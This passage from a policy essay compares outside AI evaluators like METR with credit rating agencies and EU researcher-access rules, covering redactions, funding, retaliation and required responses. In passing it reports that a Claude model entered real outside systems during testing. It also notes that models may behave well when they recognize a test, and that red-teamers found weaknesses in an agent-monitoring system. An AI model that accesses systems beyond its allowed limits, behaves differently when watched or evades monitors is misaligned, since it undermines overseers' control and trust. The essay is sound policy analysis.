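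Unlike Dogwood, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

According to 春夏冬, the terms for the embedded team let Anthropic redact only information in preset categories, but Anthropic has the final say on what falls into them. METR can still say publicly what access it got. A statute could keep the list of categories and give the final decision to a regulator. The regulator should also get the unredacted text, so that at least one reader outside the company can check the evaluator's reasoning.

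The SEC also limited use of the files to determining or monitoring ratings, which ruled out commentary. An equivalent rule for AI would let Fern publish an overall verdict on Elm's model but not a note on one broken safeguard. Narrow findings are often the most useful. According to an October 2026 entry in METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents and found new weaknesses. They did not need to judge the overall risk of OpenAI's models to do this. A statute should protect partial findings and should not copy the 10 percent condition by requiring evaluators to issue a quota of full assessments.

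### Funding

Under the SEC's program, money went to files and websites but not to ratings. AI bills could repeat this mistake by granting access without funding evaluations, though the funding needed might be modest. METR's November assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks, or a little over half a person-year. If a person-year costs $400,000, an invented figure, the labor cost about $210,000. Two such assessments a year at each of five developers would cost $2.1 million, excluding computing, which is less than a tenth of the $24 million a year for random second ratings of structured deals.

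METR can raise that kind of money. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. METR does not accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Its donors may still influence it, since people who fund research on AI risk may prefer alarming findings. That bias would be the opposite of a rating agency's.

Other evaluators depend on developers. Anthropic directly funds evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture. It said publicly that such money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government, but that neither existed yet, according to 春夏冬. Anthropic also showed members of Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).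 The company later said it would revise the draft after criticism from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Experience with credit ratings suggests that this safeguard is too weak. Even if Elm pays Fern the same fee whatever Fern finds, Fern may go easy on Elm to win next year's contract. A statute could remove that incentive by charging all developers a fee and having a neutral body assign the evaluators, much as the Franken amendment would have done for initial ratings. It could also use government evaluators, as the SAFE AI Act would. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that, with only about five leading developers, a government-run system could be faster to set up and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

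Money would not solve the shortage of experienced evaluators, whom AI companies also want to hire. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A statute could set a waiting period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, but that might make them harder to recruit.

### An audience that must respond

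Many bond buyers could ignore a low unsolicited rating because their guidelines required only one or two high ones. An AI evaluator may have even less influence over a developer's customers, who care mostly about whether the model does their work. A statute can instead require the developer or the government to respond to the evaluator's findings.

Criticism can have some effect without such a requirement. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. It also found that Anthropic had miscounted one missing survey response as a negative answer. METR expected Anthropic to change its public report accordingly. Fixing a survey takes little work, but a developer would have more reason to resist a finding that called for delaying a product.

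Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain kinds would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Most evaluation findings would fall far short of that. A statute could add a milder requirement for these, such as making the developer say publicly within 30 days what it will change or why it disagrees.

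If a favorable AI evaluation gave developers legal permission to release a model, they would have a reason to look for lenient evaluators, just as arrangers shopped for high ratings when regulators and investors required them. Instead, one serious adverse finding could trigger a government review, even if other evaluators had approved the model. The government would make the final decision, so that one mistaken evaluator could not hold up a release indefinitely.

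Outside access can also help before anyone publishes. In August 2026, while assembling records of its models' cybersecurity tests to share with METR, Anthropic found some that its own search for security incidents had missed. One of them revealed a fourth case in which a Claude model had entered a real outside system, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. The SEC had hoped that the prospect of outside scrutiny would improve hired agencies' work. This is a small example of a similar effect, although in this case an actual evaluator was waiting for the records.

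### Protection from retaliation

An arranger could punish a critical agency by quietly hiring another, and an AI developer can punish a critical evaluator by closing its account, declining its next request or threatening to sue. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes these risks and cites calls for a "safe harbour," a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

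SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot check Anthropic because it has too few staff, its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR had already disclosed the social ties, and said that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI company staff. Auditors of company accounts face stricter rules on personal relationships.

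The record so far is better than Gyges's argument would suggest. METR criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and got far more access from August onward, so Anthropic clearly did not punish it for that review. But the company had promised in public to embed outside evaluators, and cutting METR off would have been embarrassing. A less prominent evaluator might be treated differently, as might one working with a developer that had made no such promise. METR's recent experience with Anthropic also doesn't show how developers would respond to a finding that made them lose a major product.

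The EU code's ban on retaliation is a useful start, but evaluators may struggle to prove a violation. A developer that does not renew an evaluator's access can say that it wanted fresh expertise. A statute could give evaluators fixed terms of several years and require a regulator's approval to end them early. It could also stop developers from suspending accounts or suing over good-faith tests of the public interface.

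### How AI evaluators differ from rating agencies

All of these proposals assume that AI evaluators would behave somewhat like rating agencies. In several ways they don't.

The most important difference between rating agencies and AI evaluators is what they want from the companies they examine. Dogwood hoped to be hired by Alder, so publishing a low rating could cost it future income. METR is funded largely by donors who expect it to publish. Government evaluators, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, don't depend on developers' fees either, and publishing is part of their job too. Accenture is more like a rating agency. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years, according to 春夏冬, and a commercial evaluator on that scale would have a lot to lose by offending a client.

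Nonprofits and public bodies still need access to do their work. Alder was one of many arrangers, but there are only about five leading AI developers. If one shuts Fern out, Fern loses about a fifth of the developers it evaluates. Fern may therefore soften a report to keep its access, even though it takes no money from them.

AI evaluators also already publish without a commission. METR found, in its best-known research, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Anyone can run similar tests on models with a public interface. By contrast, after public loan files became available, rating agencies used them for research but were not reported to have issued unsolicited ratings. The SEC's weakest premise, that outsiders would choose to publish, looks much stronger for AI.

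Testing a model is also interactive, while a loan tape contains only what the lender collected. If the tape lacks borrowers' employment histories, Dogwood can't add them, but Fern can design a new test and run it that afternoon. Elm can often repeat the test to check Fern's result, whereas a dispute over a rating may take years to resolve. Being able to repeat a test makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a specific finding, such as a way around a safeguard. It helps less with claims about rare disasters, which another run can't settle.

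Interactive testing brings two problems that rating agencies did not have when they read loan tapes. A model may behave well because it recognizes a test, which a pool of mortgages cannot do. Tests can also harm people outside the company. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, an evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to real systems. A law that gives evaluators access to more powerful models would therefore need safety rules for evaluators as well as protections for them.

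The number of products matters too. A non-hired agency had to search many deals to find an inflated rating, while a government could examine every leading AI developer every year. But voluntary programs cover only the developers that agree to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and other developers could stay out. In a September letter to senators (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and called for mandatory audits.

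### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act offers a closer comparison in one respect, because it gives access to researchers who don't compete with the companies they study. Under Article 40, qualifying researchers can request publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the largest online platforms and search engines. For nonpublic data, they must apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.

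A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, but the regulator decides. Article 40 therefore settles who gets access and what they can see, which Anthropic's agreements with METR leave largely to the company. The researchers must make their results available to the public free of charge. Like the SEC's program, Article 40 provides no money for the research.

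Researchers quickly tried to use the public data route. In February 2025 Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit in Berlin, went to court to get data from X before Germany's election. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. By contrast, the main complaint about the SEC's program was that almost nobody asked to see the files.

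The route to nonpublic data opened only on October 29, 2025. Researchers have to win approval, get the data and analyze them before they can publish, so 13 months is too short to judge the route by the number of studies. The early disputes are better evidence of demand for access than of results. They suggest that when researchers are rewarded for publishing, the first obstacle is getting the company to comply.

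AI developers would have reasons similar to the arrangers' for resisting outside access, and more sensitive information to protect. The SEC's program did not penalize arrangers directly and relied on hired agencies to hold them to their promises. The Digital Services Act puts the duty on the platform and lets regulators fine it. An AI statute would need an equivalent penalty for developers, and evaluators would need a way to complain that does not depend on the developer's goodwill.

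Article 40 also leaves open who should count as a researcher. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) recommended admitting nonprofits and investigative journalists to Article 40's vetted route and creating similar access under the AI Act, with legal protection for those who use it. Journalists would be harder to hold to confidentiality rules than a small contracted team, but they are less likely to want a job at the company or to want to be invited back.
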